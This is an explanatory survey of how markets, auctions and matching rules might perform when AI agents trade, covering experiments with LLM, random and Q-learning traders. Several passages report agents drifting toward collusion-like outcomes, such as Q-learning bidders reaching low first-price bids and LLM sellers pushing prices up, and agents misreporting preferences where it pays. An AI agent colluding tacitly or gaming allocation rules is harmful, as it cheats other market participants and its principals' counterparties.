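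According to Henrich and colleagues, a person's wealth, age or sex did not explain how they played the ultimatum game, but their group's way of life explained much more. People offered more in societies where they bought and sold more and where everyday work paid off through cooperation. In many places, play seemed to follow a familiar local practice. The rules were the same everywhere, but people brought to the game an understanding of gifts, debts and sharing that was not in the rules.

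Legal systems offer a larger test, since many countries took their laws from elsewhere. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) compared how effectively legal institutions worked in 49 countries, using ratings of matters such as court efficiency and corruption. Institutions worked better in countries that had developed their own law, and in those that had adapted imported law to local conditions or whose people already knew its basic principles, than in countries that had received foreign law without either advantage. How a country received its law mattered more than whether that law came from, say, the English or the French legal family.

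If nobody understands a statute, people have little reason to go to court over it, and lawyers get little practice in applying it. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because no one assigned laws to countries at random. A conquered or badly governed country may have received its law without preparation and also had weak courts for other reasons.

*Unbundling Institutions* (2003) gives a different reason for caution. It separates law that protects citizens' property from seizure by governments and powerful elites from law that enforces private contracts, and uses colonial history to estimate the effect of each. Protection from seizure had a large effect on long-run growth, investment and financial development. Contract law appeared to affect only the ways in which savings reach borrowers. A likely reason is that people can work around bad contract law. A merchant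 who doesn't trust the courts can sell only to relatives or ask for payment in advance, but has no comparable way to protect the shop from a governor who wants to seize it. Imported contract law that works badly in court may therefore do less economic damage than one would expect.

An institution may be robust partly because of the people in it. Trade can survive poor rules because the participants supply something the rules lack, such as family ties, reputations or shared practices. Communities that manage a pasture or a fishery through local norms do the same. If AI agents take over the trading, they may follow the official rules perfectly but leave out the informal arrangements that made those rules bearable.

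### How well the pattern holds

These studies suggest that results vary little between groups of people when competition and limited means mostly determine them, and vary a good deal when an institution depends on fairness, trust or familiarity with the law. The evidence for this pattern is uneven. The small-scale societies played bargaining and sharing games, not the nine-buyer market game. Comparing their offers with students' auction prices changes both the rules and the people, so the difference could come from either. The four-city experiment and the classroom data are more convincing because they cover both kinds of game in the same places, but their range of people is much narrower.

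When a contract leaves something important open, the results can depend on how many people return a favour, even in a competitive market. The buyer of a standard bag of flour knows what will arrive, but an employer who hires a worker at a fixed wage doesn't know how hard the worker will try. In laboratory versions of such labour markets, employers often paid well above the lowest wage that workers would have accepted, and better-paid workers tended to put in more effort. Jobseekers outnumbered jobs, and competition among them could have driven wages down, but employers who wanted effort had a reason to keep paying more.

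The pattern is also a weaker guide to how buyers and sellers divide the gains than to prices. Inconsistent children paid prices close to the prediction but still left more of the gains to the sellers. For a parent who sends an AI representative to buy sports cards, that difference may matter more than whether the market as a whole is efficient.

### Why human variety is weak evidence about AI agents

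Every participant in these samples was human, so the success of the same rules in Tokyo and Ljubljana, and with dealers and ten-year-olds, doesn't show that they will work for AI agents. The participants all read, thought and traded at human speed, could be in only one place at a time, and expected to grow old and die. Because these traits were the same in every sample, comparing the samples can't show whether the rules depend on them to work.

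The outcome of the nine-buyer game can depend on how many of the buyers are independent. Suppose one firm runs all nine as copies of the same AI agent and wants to pay as little as possible. Eight copies offer nothing and the ninth offers 5 tokens. No copy has broken a rule, but the seller can only accept or reject that one offer. The market game has become the ultimatum game, and the result depends on what the seller thinks is fair. The original experiment did not show this because the nine buyers in every city were separate people, each with their own money.

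Speed could matter in the classroom auctions. Prices started some way from the predicted level and approached it as students made offers with an on-screen slider. An agent that trades in milliseconds could collect most of the early bargains before any student had acted. The closing price might be the same, but most of the gains could go to the agent's owner.

Some institutions also depend, less obviously, on participants having bodies and limited lifespans. Cigarettes held their value in the camp partly because prisoners wanted to smoke them. An AI representative buying for a smoker would preserve that demand, but an independent AI participant would have no use for cigarettes except to trade them. Similarly, the ratings of courts in 49 countries describe how law works when five years in prison is a large part of a person's life.

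A good reply to all this is that some results don't depend on a sample of people, because they assume little or nothing about minds. Becker's law of demand for random buyers needs little more than a budget. The nine-buyer result needs only slightly more, namely two buyers who act separately and would each prefer a small gain to none. Experiments in another twenty cities would add little support for arguments of this kind, and the lack of experiments with AI agents weakens them only slightly.

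The reply succeeds wherever the conditions of the argument hold, and those conditions can be checked directly. A market operator can find out whether a spending limit stops an agent from paying more, and whether nine accounts belong to nine principals. It is harder to find out whether agents with different owners will make the same choice at the same moment because they run on the same model. No such argument is available where an institution has relied on a common idea of a fair offer, or on people who know what a court is for. In those cases, researchers can learn how AI agents will behave only by observing them, and observing people from more countries is a poor substitute.

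## Markets that find prices, with human, random and AI traders

In a double auction, the traders' own bids and asks determine the price, whereas Becker's random buyers respond to a price that somebody else has set. Most large stock exchanges are double auctions, as are many commodity exchanges and wholesale electricity markets. Researchers have run double auctions with people, with programs that choose at random and with LLMs, which allows an unusually close comparison of different participants under similar rules.

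Each buyer has a value, the most the good is worth to them, and each seller has a cost, the least they can accept without a loss. Nobody else can see these figures. Suppose the best bid so far is 4, the best ask is 8, and a buyer is next to act. The exchange rejects a bid of 4 or less because it doesn't improve on the best one. A bid of 5 becomes the new best bid. A bid of 8 or more buys the good immediately at the posted price of 8. The same rules apply to sellers in reverse, and a pair that has traded drops out while the others continue. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, though exchanges differ in the details.

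A trade creates a gain equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price only divides that gain between them. Someone who knew every value and cost could find the largest possible total gain by matching the highest-value buyer with the lowest-cost seller, then the next pair, and so on until the next buyer's value fell below the next seller's cost. At the competitive price, exactly these buyers and sellers want to trade. No trader knows enough to calculate that price, yet people came close to it in experiments that Vernon Smith published in 1962. In one market with a competitive price of $2.00, the typical distance of actual prices from it fell from 11.8% to 3.5% over five rounds.

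### Traders who choose at random

Gode and Sunder (1993) asked how much the traders' intelligence contributes to this result. They ran markets of twelve traders, some with people and some with programs that drew their bids and asks at random. The people were graduate business students, as Ladley notes. Some of the programs could name any price, so a buyer could easily pay more than the good was worth to it. The others were restricted so that buyers never bid more than the good was worth to them and sellers never asked for less than their cost.

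This one restriction raised the share of possible gains that the programs captured to "close to 100 percent". *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) describes the scores as virtually indistinguishable from those of the human markets. According to Aldridge's *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the unconstrained programs did not reach that level. Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure rather than from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

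Two small markets show the reason. Each has two buyers and two sellers, who each want to trade one unit. In the first market, the buyers' values are 10 and 6 and the sellers' costs are 3 and 7. In the second, the values are 10 and 4 and the costs are 3 and 9. The largest possible total gain in both is 7, from a single trade between the buyer with a value of 10 and the seller with a cost of 3. The table shows the total gain if traders accept any trade in which nobody loses money, and keep trading until no such trade is left.

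| Who trades first | Values 10 and 6, costs 3 and 7 | Values 10 and 4, costs 3 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| High-value buyer and low-cost seller | 7 | 7 |
| High-value buyer and high-cost seller | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Low-value buyer and low-cost seller | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

In the first market, traders get at least 6 of the possible 7, whatever order they trade in. In the second, a bad start leaves them with only 2.

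Random traders make a bad start less often in the second market than in the first. Suppose a buyer and a seller are paired at random. The buyer names a random price between 0 and the buyer's value, the seller names a random price between the seller's cost and 12, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The best trade comes first about 61% of the time in the first market. In the second it comes first about 90% of the time, because a buyer with a value of 10 and a seller with a cost of 9 rarely name prices that allow a trade. As a result, the average gains are almost the same, at 6.6 and 6.5.

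The auction's rules also tend to keep out the wrong traders. Once somebody has bid 5, a buyer with a value of 4 can't outbid them and has to wait. Likewise, a seller with a cost of 9 can't undercut an ask of 8. Gode and Sunder gave a similar explanation for their result, which *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) calls a progressive narrowing of the traders' opportunities.

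The double auction therefore guarantees efficiency in the first market but only makes it likely in the second. Gode and Sunder (1997), in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient*, also found that efficiency depends on the shape of demand and supply as well as on the rules. Likely efficiency is enough while traders' errors are random, but it may not be if the seller with a cost of 9 has a fast AI agent that always reaches the best buyer first.

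Prices are less robust than total gains. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the average price among random traders can be far from the competitive one when demand and supply are not symmetrical. Suppose every buyer has a value of 10, every seller has a cost of 5, and there are more sellers than buyers. The competitive price is 5, because a seller without a customer would undercut anything higher. Random traders who avoid losses trade at prices anywhere between 5 and 10, so their average price is above 5. They still capture all the gains, but the sellers get money that the buyers would have kept at the competitive price.

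Cliff responded with Zero Intelligence Plus (ZIP), a program that adjusts its profit margin as it watches the market. According to *Time Matters* (2021), markets of ZIP traders behaved much like human ones in all of Smith's original set-ups, whether symmetrical or not. A little learning therefore seems to be enough to restore the human-like behaviour that is lost when programs trade at random. Individual traders also do worse under random trading than the market totals suggest. Gode and Sunder noted that profits among the random programs were further from the competitive pattern than profits among people. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, a replication of Gode and Sunder's experiment, found that their result depends on a detail of the trading rules that earlier readers had missed.

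The ban on losses is also a stronger condition than Becker's budget. An exchange can refuse an order that an account can't cover, but it can't screen out orders that would make the buyer worse off without information about what the good is worth to the buyer. In the laboratory, Gode and Sunder could write the limits into the programs because they assigned the values themselves. In an ordinary market, someone who uses an AI representative has to supply the limit, as the student does by telling the agent not to pay more than 300 euros for a bicycle. If the student sets the limit above what the bicycle is worth to them, or the agent ignores the limit, the agent can trade at a loss, which Gode and Sunder's restriction ruled out.

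### Software and people in one market

The random programs had traded only with one another, but in 2001 Das and co-authors at IBM put software and people into the same double auction. They ran six experiments, each with about equal numbers of people and software traders. The software traders in each experiment were all of one type, using either ZIP or IBM's modified version of another strategy. Cliff reports in *ZIP60* that ZIP outperformed the human traders.

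The near-perfect efficiency that Gode and Sunder found would be little help to a person trading against such software without an agent. The pace of trading also seems to matter. In later experiments of the same kind, researchers ran the software both at a human pace and faster than any person could react. The markets with slower software converged better on the competitive price and captured more of the gains from trade.

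### Markets of LLM traders

Struski and colleagues repeated Smith's experiment with LLM agents. Each market had eleven buyers and eleven sellers, all running on the same model. The competitive result was six trades at $2.00, and the possible gains came to $7.50 a round. The researchers repeated each five-round market ten times. They compared the agents with the people in Smith's experiment, but they don't report what share of the possible gains those people captured.

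| Traders | Trades, round 5 | Average price, round 5 | Spread of prices around $2.00, rounds 1 and 5 | Share of gains, rounds 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6%, 11.7% | 79%, 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7%, 28.1% | 83%, 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1%, 15.6% | 47%, 67% |
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8%, 3.5% | – |

None of the models fully reached the competitive result, and only GPT-5.4 mini moved steadily towards it. GPT-5.4 did worst, capturing 36% of the gains in the fourth round. An earlier replication by Jia and Yuan in 2024, which used other models and a different version of the auction, also found no convergence.

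The agents lost most of these gains by holding out for better prices. The researchers had told them to maximise profit, but not how to weigh a better price against the risk of no trade. Most agents improved the best bid or ask one cent at a time. Gemini's agents would accept an offer when the gap between bid and ask was still about 50 cents, but GPT-5.4's agents mostly waited until it had almost closed. The 22 traders shared 300 turns per round, and closing a $1 gap one cent at a time can take 100 of them.

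Holding out for a better price can be sensible for an individual trader, and no rule can completely remove the damage it does. In 1983, Myerson and Satterthwaite studied a single buyer and a single seller who each know only their own value or cost. They proved that no voluntary arrangement completes every worthwhile trade between such a pair without an outside subsidy. Gode and Sunder's programs largely avoid the problem because they don't hold out. A random buyer sometimes offers nearly as much as the good is worth to it, which is bad for the buyer but helps the market to clear.

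The two experiments used different markets, so they don't establish that random traders do better than GPT-5.4. Struski and colleagues accept that more turns might have produced more trades, though delays also waste gains from trade. Setting a minimum price step, as exchanges usually do, might help, since steps of 25 cents would close a $1 gap in four moves. The researchers did not test this. They also did not design the experiment to isolate the effect of model size, so the smallest model's success may have another cause.

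Some of the agents' behaviour would worry a principal even in an efficient market. With GPT-5.4, the side that posted second almost always opened with its true limit. For example, a buyer that could pay up to $3.00 bid $3.00, although it could have started lower and raised its bid later. People who bargain for themselves seldom reveal their limit so readily.

In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) simulated a double auction in which small producers sell electricity to their neighbours, with copies of one LLM as both buyers and sellers. At first, the LLM agents traded more than random bidders or a simple learning program, since they didn't need a period of trial and error. Later, the sellers pushed prices above the predicted level and took a growing share of the gains from trade, and the split was still changing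 when the simulation ended. Struski and colleagues warn that high prices among LLM traders are hard to attribute to collusion if such traders miss the competitive price anyway.

Shares are a harder test, because their buyers also care about what others will pay later. In experimental share markets, people often produce bubbles, in which the price climbs well above what a share is worth and then collapses. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) ran this type of market with LLMs and found prices near the true value, with only weak bubbles. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested fourteen models and found that prices, averaged across all of them, rose and fell much as they do with human traders.

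In Ouyang and Sui's market, a share pays 0.4 or 1.0 units each period with equal probability, or 0.7 on average. Cash earns 5% interest, so 14 units of cash also earn 0.7. The share is therefore worth 14, and a buyout at the end keeps that value constant. Twenty copies of the same model trade for twenty periods. Copies of DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B kept the price almost exactly at 14, while copies of the older Llama 3.1 70B missed it by about 11 units in a typical period. These differences between models probably explain much of the disagreement with Henning and colleagues. The difference between the two Llama models also supports Hadfield and Koh's warning about applying findings from one generation of models to the next.

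Ouyang and Sui then mixed two models in one market, with twelve copies of each. For some pairs, the error fell between those of the two models alone, so the steadier model reduced the effect of the other. For other pairs, the error was about as large as that of the more bubble-prone model alone. A supervisor who certifies each model separately could therefore miss how they behave together.

Across the models, agents expected recent price rises to continue and traded on that expectation. Human investors often forecast a rise but do little about it, because they are busy, unsure or put off by the cost of trading. That inertia may protect human markets from some of the investors' bad forecasts. Ouyang and Sui were able to shrink the bubbles by instructing agents to avoid particular biases, and they suggest that regulators might use such instructions as guardrails. But on a real exchange, thousands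 of principals and developers write the agents' instructions, rather than one researcher as in an experiment, and a principal who expects to profit from a bubble has a reason to leave the guardrails out.

Henning and colleagues also found that LLM traders' strategies varied less than people's. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, more shares changed hands when agents' forecasts differed more, since a trade needs a willing seller and a willing buyer. A market dominated by one model might therefore have little trade in quiet times and too many sellers after bad news, though neither experiment tested this directly.

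The type of AI also matters. In another simulation, economists at the European Central Bank compared LLM investors with investors driven by Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions work best. The Q-learning investors coordinated well but were prone to extreme runs, in which many investors withdraw their money at once. The LLM investors ran less often, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. AI traders therefore don't necessarily all move together, and supervisors who plan only for runs may be surprised by how they behave.

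### Speed and batch auctions

Exchanges had to deal with fast trading software long before LLMs. The ECB cites an estimate that trading algorithms based on machine learning account for 60–70% of share trading by volume in the United States and other major markets. Much of the concern about such software dates from the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. Aldridge summarises later research by Kirilenko and co-authors, who found that high-frequency traders, firms whose software trades within fractions of a second, made the crash worse as other offers to trade disappeared, but did not cause it.

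Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in 2015 that the trading rule itself creates a wasteful race for speed. Suppose a dealer, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell, offers to sell a share at 100.10. News then raises the share's value to 100.50. The dealer tries to withdraw the offer, while nine rival firms try to accept it and make 40 cents. If all ten are equally fast, the dealer is first only one time in ten. Any firm can improve its chances by paying for a faster connection, but then the others must pay too, and nobody ends up ahead. The dealer covers the expected losses by quoting slightly worse prices to everyone. Aquilina and co-authors used message records from the London Stock Exchange and found that such races are frequent, last microseconds and make up a substantial part of trading.

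Budish and his co-authors proposed frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then clears them all at a single price. The dealer has time to withdraw the old offer. If the offer is still there when the interval ends, the nine rivals can't win it by arriving early and have to outbid one another. This pushes the price towards 100.50, much as competition among the nine buyers did in the four-city market game. Being a microsecond faster is no longer profitable, so there is no need to ban fast traders.

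Batches might also make crashes less severe. Jagannathan (2022), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, took sequences of orders from a continuous market and recalculated the trades as if the exchange had cleared the orders in batches. One-second batches changed very little, but one-minute batches reduced the severity of crashes a lot. The calculation assumes that traders would have sent the same orders in a batch market, but they might have behaved differently if they knew they had to wait a minute.

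In a batch auction market, no one can trade between auctions, so prices are slow to reflect news. Aldridge considers this a serious drawback and points to Taiwan, which switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in March 2020. Lee and co-authors found that after the switch, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices reflected news better, while large companies' prices reflected news about as well as before. Fast traders got more of the benefit, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

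Other researchers found that the switch increased trading costs. The switch coincided with the start of the pandemic, which makes any before-and-after comparison hard to interpret. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) credits continuous trading with narrower gaps between bids and asks and more stable prices, but Citadel Securities is a market maker with a commercial interest in the answer.

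European exchanges already run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. In a 2019 review, the European regulator ESMA found that traders had tied 99.9% of their orders in these auctions to reference prices from elsewhere. The auctions' results therefore provide little evidence of how well such auctions would find prices without a continuous market to copy from.

Investors have meanwhile been moving to the closing auction, a much older kind of batch auction that sets one price at the end of the day. *The Market Is the Reward* cites figures for Euronext Amsterdam from a 2026 European Central Bank paper by Álvaro Cartea and co-authors. Excluding firms that trade on their own account, the continuous market's share of trading in large companies fell from 65% in 2020 to under 45% in 2025. Liquidnet's *Liquidity Landscape Q2* (2026) puts closing auctions at 24.3% of the European trading it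 tracks, and continuous trading on public exchanges at 42.1%, almost five percentage points lower than a year earlier. Some investors may be avoiding faster traders, but the shift isn't clear evidence of this, because index funds have their own reason to trade at the closing price.

In *AI in Capital Markets*, the Dutch financial regulator AFM calls for a reassessment of whether market infrastructure still suits increasingly autonomous models. *The Market Is the Reward* is an early test of one possible change, replacing continuous trading with batch clearing, in a simulated market for contracts on whether a dataset will appear within twelve days. Ten principals use strong agents, ten use weaker agents, and ten slow traders trade for themselves, acting in only 30% of the trading steps. Under continuous trading, the agents always act before the slow traders, whereas batch clearing gives everyone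 who trades in a step the same price.

Batch clearing raised the slow traders' average result from a loss of 3.4 to a profit of 9.2. When the market contained only agents, batch clearing made no difference. Budish's argument would lead us to expect this if the agents' advantage is mainly that they go first. The result is also close to what the designers built in, since they set every parameter, including the rule that agents go first.

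Batch clearing did not protect slow traders in a second version, in which Claude models read news items about the datasets and supplied the agents' forecasts but did not trade themselves. It still improved the market's overall score, but the slow traders' profit fell slightly, by 0.83 with a margin of 0.63. Claude's forecasts were more moderate, so the agents no longer traded far ahead of the slow traders, who therefore had less to gain from batch clearing. This version covered only six simulated worlds, compared with forty in the first, so it can't settle whether batch clearing protects slow traders. An exchange that wants to protect them would first have to find out whether the agents in its own market profit from trading ahead of them.

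## Auctions and matching systems that ask participants what they want

In double auctions between LLM agents, Struski and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 agents lost gains by holding out for a better price. Some institutions try to remove the reason to hold out by asking participants what they want, in a sealed bid or a ranked list, and then applying a fixed rule to the answers. This works best when honest answers are also the most profitable.

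Suppose a student is bidding in a sealed-bid auction for a used bicycle that is worth 300 euros to them. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and the student should bid exactly 300. Bidding 260 instead changes the result only if the best rival bid is between 260 and 300. If it is 280, the student misses the chance to buy the bicycle for 20 euros less than it is worth to them. Bidding 340 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between 300 and 340, in which case the student wins but pays more than the bicycle is worth to them. Because the student's bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay, they don't need to predict what rivals will bid.

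In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bid. A bid of 300 can't bring any gain, so the student has to bid less, and how much less depends on the rivals. Say there are two of them, each bids two-thirds of what the bicycle is worth to them, and that value is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. The chance that both bid less than *b* grows with *b*², so the student's average gain is largest where (300 − *b*) × *b*² is largest, at *b* = 200. That is also two-thirds of the student's value, so nobody has a reason to change. For *n* such bidders, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, give the equilibrium bid as

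*b* = *v* × (*n* − 1) / *n*,

where *v* is the bidder's value. With ten bidders, the student should bid 270. A student who expects three bidders and meets ten will probably bid too little and lose.

### Rules that do not depend on beliefs

In 1987, the economist Robert Wilson complained that theories of trading assumed too much shared knowledge. The bidding formula for a first-price auction, for example, assumes that every bidder knows how the others' values are distributed, and knows that the others know it too. Wilson thought the theory would become useful in practice only as economists weakened such assumptions. His demand that rules should work without detailed knowledge of participants' beliefs became known as the Wilson doctrine.

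*Robust Mechanism Design* (2005), by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, asks when a rule produces the intended result whatever participants believe about one another and about one another's beliefs. In a broad class of settings, it does so only if each participant would still want to be honest after learning everyone else's information, provided the others are honest. When each participant's wants depend only on their own information, this condition is the same as strategy-proofness.

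A rule is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting what they want. In the earlier notation, with *m*₋ᵢ for the messages of everyone except participant *i* and *u*ᵢ for how much *i* values an outcome,

*u*ᵢ(*g*(*e*ᵢ, *m*₋ᵢ)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*g*(*m*ᵢ, *m*₋ᵢ))

for every possible *m*ᵢ and *m*₋ᵢ. An honest report does at least as well as any other, whatever the others send. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, contrasts this with a weaker standard, under which honesty only has to be best on average over what the others might report. A designer who relies on the weaker standard has to know what participants expect. That is harder with AI agents, whose expectations come from training and instructions that the designer can't see and that may change with the next update.

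Strategy-proofness assumes that participants know what they want, or that an AI representative has learned it correctly from its principal. It also assumes that they care only about the outcome of this one auction or allocation, act alone, use only one identity, and face an operator who follows the rule. An auctioneer who adds a fake bid of 299 after reading the student's bid of 300 turns a second-price auction into something close to a first-price one.

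Even where these assumptions hold, participants may not recognise that honesty is best. Strategy-proofness also does not make the result fair or efficient, since giving the bicycle to a random bidder for free is strategy-proof too. And strategy-proofness is often unavailable. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem as a reminder of how narrow the guarantee is. Under this theorem, if voters can rank three or more options in any order, and any option can win, a voting rule is strategy-proof only if one voter's top choice always wins. The theorem does not apply to single-item auctions because bidders pay money and want only one thing.

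### Families who know the rules and families who don't

School admissions show what happens when participants can do better by misreporting what they want. Suppose three schools, North, South and East, have one place each, and Ana, Ben and Carla all prefer North, then South, then East. Carla has priority at North, and Ana has priority over Ben at South. Under the rule that Boston once used, each school permanently fills its places from those who ranked it first, and only then considers those who ranked it second. If all three rank the schools honestly, Carla gets North, Ana gets South and Ben gets East.

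Ben's parents know how the system works, so they put South first. South accepts him at once. Ana applies to North, is rejected, and then finds South full, although she had priority there. She ends up at East.

Deferred acceptance, which Boston adopted instead, makes every acceptance provisional until the end. South holds Ben's application but rejects it when Ana applies. North then turns him down in favour of Carla, and he goes to East, the same school he would have got with an honest list. The rule is strategy-proof for the children.

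Pathak and Sönmez's *Leveling the Playing Field* (2008) showed that Ana's bad luck is part of a pattern. When some families are sincere and others respond strategically, the equilibria under the old rule look as if the sincere children had lost their priority to the strategic ones. Pathak and Sönmez noted that districts such as Denver and Minneapolis used the same rule. In Boston, advice circulating among parents included finding a less popular school as a "safe" second choice. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues found that many children left without a place could have got into a school on their list with a different strategy. This unfairness to sincere families was a critical argument in Boston's decision to change the rule.

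The result depends on how schools rank children. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, studied large systems with coarse priorities, in which a school treats many children as equals. They found that many sincere children do better under the old rule than under deferred acceptance and many do worse, and the same is true of sophisticated children. Deferred acceptance therefore doesn't help every sincere family. The stronger argument for it is that families shouldn't need to study the system to use it safely.

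### Honesty that is easy to see

People often misreport even when honesty is best. In Shengwu Li's 2017 experiments with sealed second-price auctions, about half of the bids were honest and about 40% were above the bidder's value, according to the figures Shah and colleagues use. Li's explanation was that the usual proof that honesty is best is too demanding for bidders. The student might gain nothing from an honest bid of 300 against some rival bids, but win the bicycle for 50 with a bid of 260 against others. To see that 260 is still no better, the student has to compare the two bids against the same rival bids, case by case.

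An ascending clock auction avoids this comparison. The price rises until only one bidder is left, who pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. At a price of 200, the student can stay in and still leave before the price passes 300, so staying can't bring a loss, and leaving brings nothing. Li called a rule obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where a participant could first depart from honesty, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. From published averages, Shah and colleagues estimate that people's bids in sealed auctions differed from the honest bid by 9.3% of the average honest bid. They estimate 5.8% for clock auctions and 3.5% for clock auctions that also showed when rivals dropped out.

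LLMs have had similar trouble, though their errors often run the other way. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) put four older models in auctions with three bidders and values between $0 and $49. In sealed second-price auctions, the models' bids were on average $0.50 to $5.30 too low. Clock auctions reduced the average shortfall to between $0.10 and $1.20. The models' short written plans often recommended bidding just below value to keep a profit margin, which is sensible only in a first-price auction. GPT-4o, one of the four models, bid between 82% and 88% of value on average whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

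Instructions also affected the size of the models' errors. Asking the models to think about what rivals would do raised their average error from $3.16 to $3.93, although the rule makes rivals' plans irrelevant. Telling them to be risk-averse raised it from $3.20 to $4.71, so a principal who asks an agent to be careful may lose more auctions. A short explanation that the bid determines whether you win, but not what you pay, cut the error to $1.95. None of the 600 plans written after that explanation repeated it, so a principal who checked only the plans would have missed the improvement.

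Two more capable models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, bid their true values when given the standard wording. When Zhu, Shah and Parkes described the same rule as a "price to win" equal to the highest bid from any other player, GPT-5 was unaffected, but Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of its plans, it had correctly worked out the best bid for a first-price auction, two-thirds of its value, but applied it to the wrong auction. Whoever writes the description of an auction may therefore influence what some agents bid.

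### Whether AI advice makes simple rules unnecessary

If most people misreport because they don't understand the rules, good advice might help as much as a better rule. In the school example, Ana's adviser could tell her to put South first too. Her priority would then count again, and the three children would get the same places as under deferred acceptance. Pathak and Sönmez's theorem also suggests this, because sincere children lose priority only to sophisticated ones, and perfect advice for everybody would make every child sophisticated.

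But good advice under the old rule depends on predicting what other families will do, and a family with a better adviser could still take a place from one with a worse adviser. Many families might also use the same AI system, and if it recommends the same "safe" school to all of them, they can no longer count on getting a place there.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested how well LLM agents handle such rules. Five agents, given everyone's preferences and priorities, ranked five places, such as jobs or schools. The agents ran on either Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning switched off. The table compares their honesty with that of people in earlier experiments. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance overrides some priorities to give applicants places they like better, but some applicants can gain by misreporting their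 preferences.

| Rule | Strategy-proof | Honest lists, people | Honest lists, LLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | about 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | about 70% | 87% |
| Choosing in random order | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |

People reported their preferences more honestly than the agents did under the adjusted rule, but less honestly under the strategy-proof one. The comparison for random order is rough because the human experiments used different instructions. The agents also misreported often under Boston's old rule, and doing so frequently got them a better place. Under the adjusted rule, misreporting often left them worse off.

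Agents did not always answer honestly under strategy-proof rules, where no applicant can gain by lying. Under one such rule, top trading cycles, applicants in effect exchange their priorities, and Gemini's agents gave honest lists only 70–90% of the time in most cases. Some agents named the rules and their best strategies without prompting, so their knowledge probably comes partly from published texts. They might answer honestly less often under an unfamiliar rule.

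The rules still helped produce stable matchings, in which no applicant and school would both rather have each other than what they got. Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86% of runs in every setting. When the agents negotiated freely in randomly assigned pairs, the share never exceeded 60%. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that markets of LLM agents may need stricter strategy-proofness than human ones, because agents will exploit opportunities that people overlook. That seems right for this kind of institution. AI advice makes a strategy-proof rule much easier for people to use, but it makes a rule that isn't strategy-proof more dangerous for anyone without a good adviser. Under deferred acceptance, families would still benefit from knowing which school suits their child, but not from predicting how other families will rank schools.

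### Learning programs in repeated auctions

In most online advertising auctions, software places the bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated such auctions with two Q-learning programs. Each item was worth 1 to both programs, which could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. After a million auctions, the programs in second-price auctions were bidding 0.95, the highest bid allowed. In first-price auctions, the seller received only 0.24 on average, even though no one had designed the programs to collude.

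Strategy-proofness doesn't seem to explain why the programs bid competitively in the second-price auction but not in the first-price auction, which lacks it. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested auctions in which the winner paid a mixture of the two bids. These aren't strategy-proof, yet the programs still bid competitively when the price was close to the second-highest bid. The difference seems to come from what happens after one program outbids the other. Suppose both have been bidding 0.30 and one moves to 0.60. In a first-price auction, it learns that 0.35 would have won at a lower price, so it moves back down, and the two can meet again at a low bid. In a second-price auction, it pays 0.30 either way, so it has no reason to lower its bid.

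Giving the programs the lowest bid that would have won each auction largely removed the problem. They could then calculate what every other bid would have earned, and bids in first-price auctions rose close to the competitive level. Google began giving advertisers this information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price.

Later work makes the result look less general. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low bids depend on the values the programs assign to each bid before they start learning. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) found that the format hardly mattered for simple Q-learning programs. Second-price auctions earned more with learning programs that use information about each item, and first-price auctions earned more with software that spreads a fixed budget over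 many auctions. A seller therefore can't choose a format based on strategy-proofness alone and has to know roughly what software the bidders use.

### One bidder under several names

An auctioneer with several items can extend the second-price rule with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule. Bidders report what each item or combination is worth to them, and the auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each winner pays the loss they cause the other bidders, which is the total value the others could have had without that winner minus the value they get now. The rule is strategy-proof if every bidder bids under only one name.

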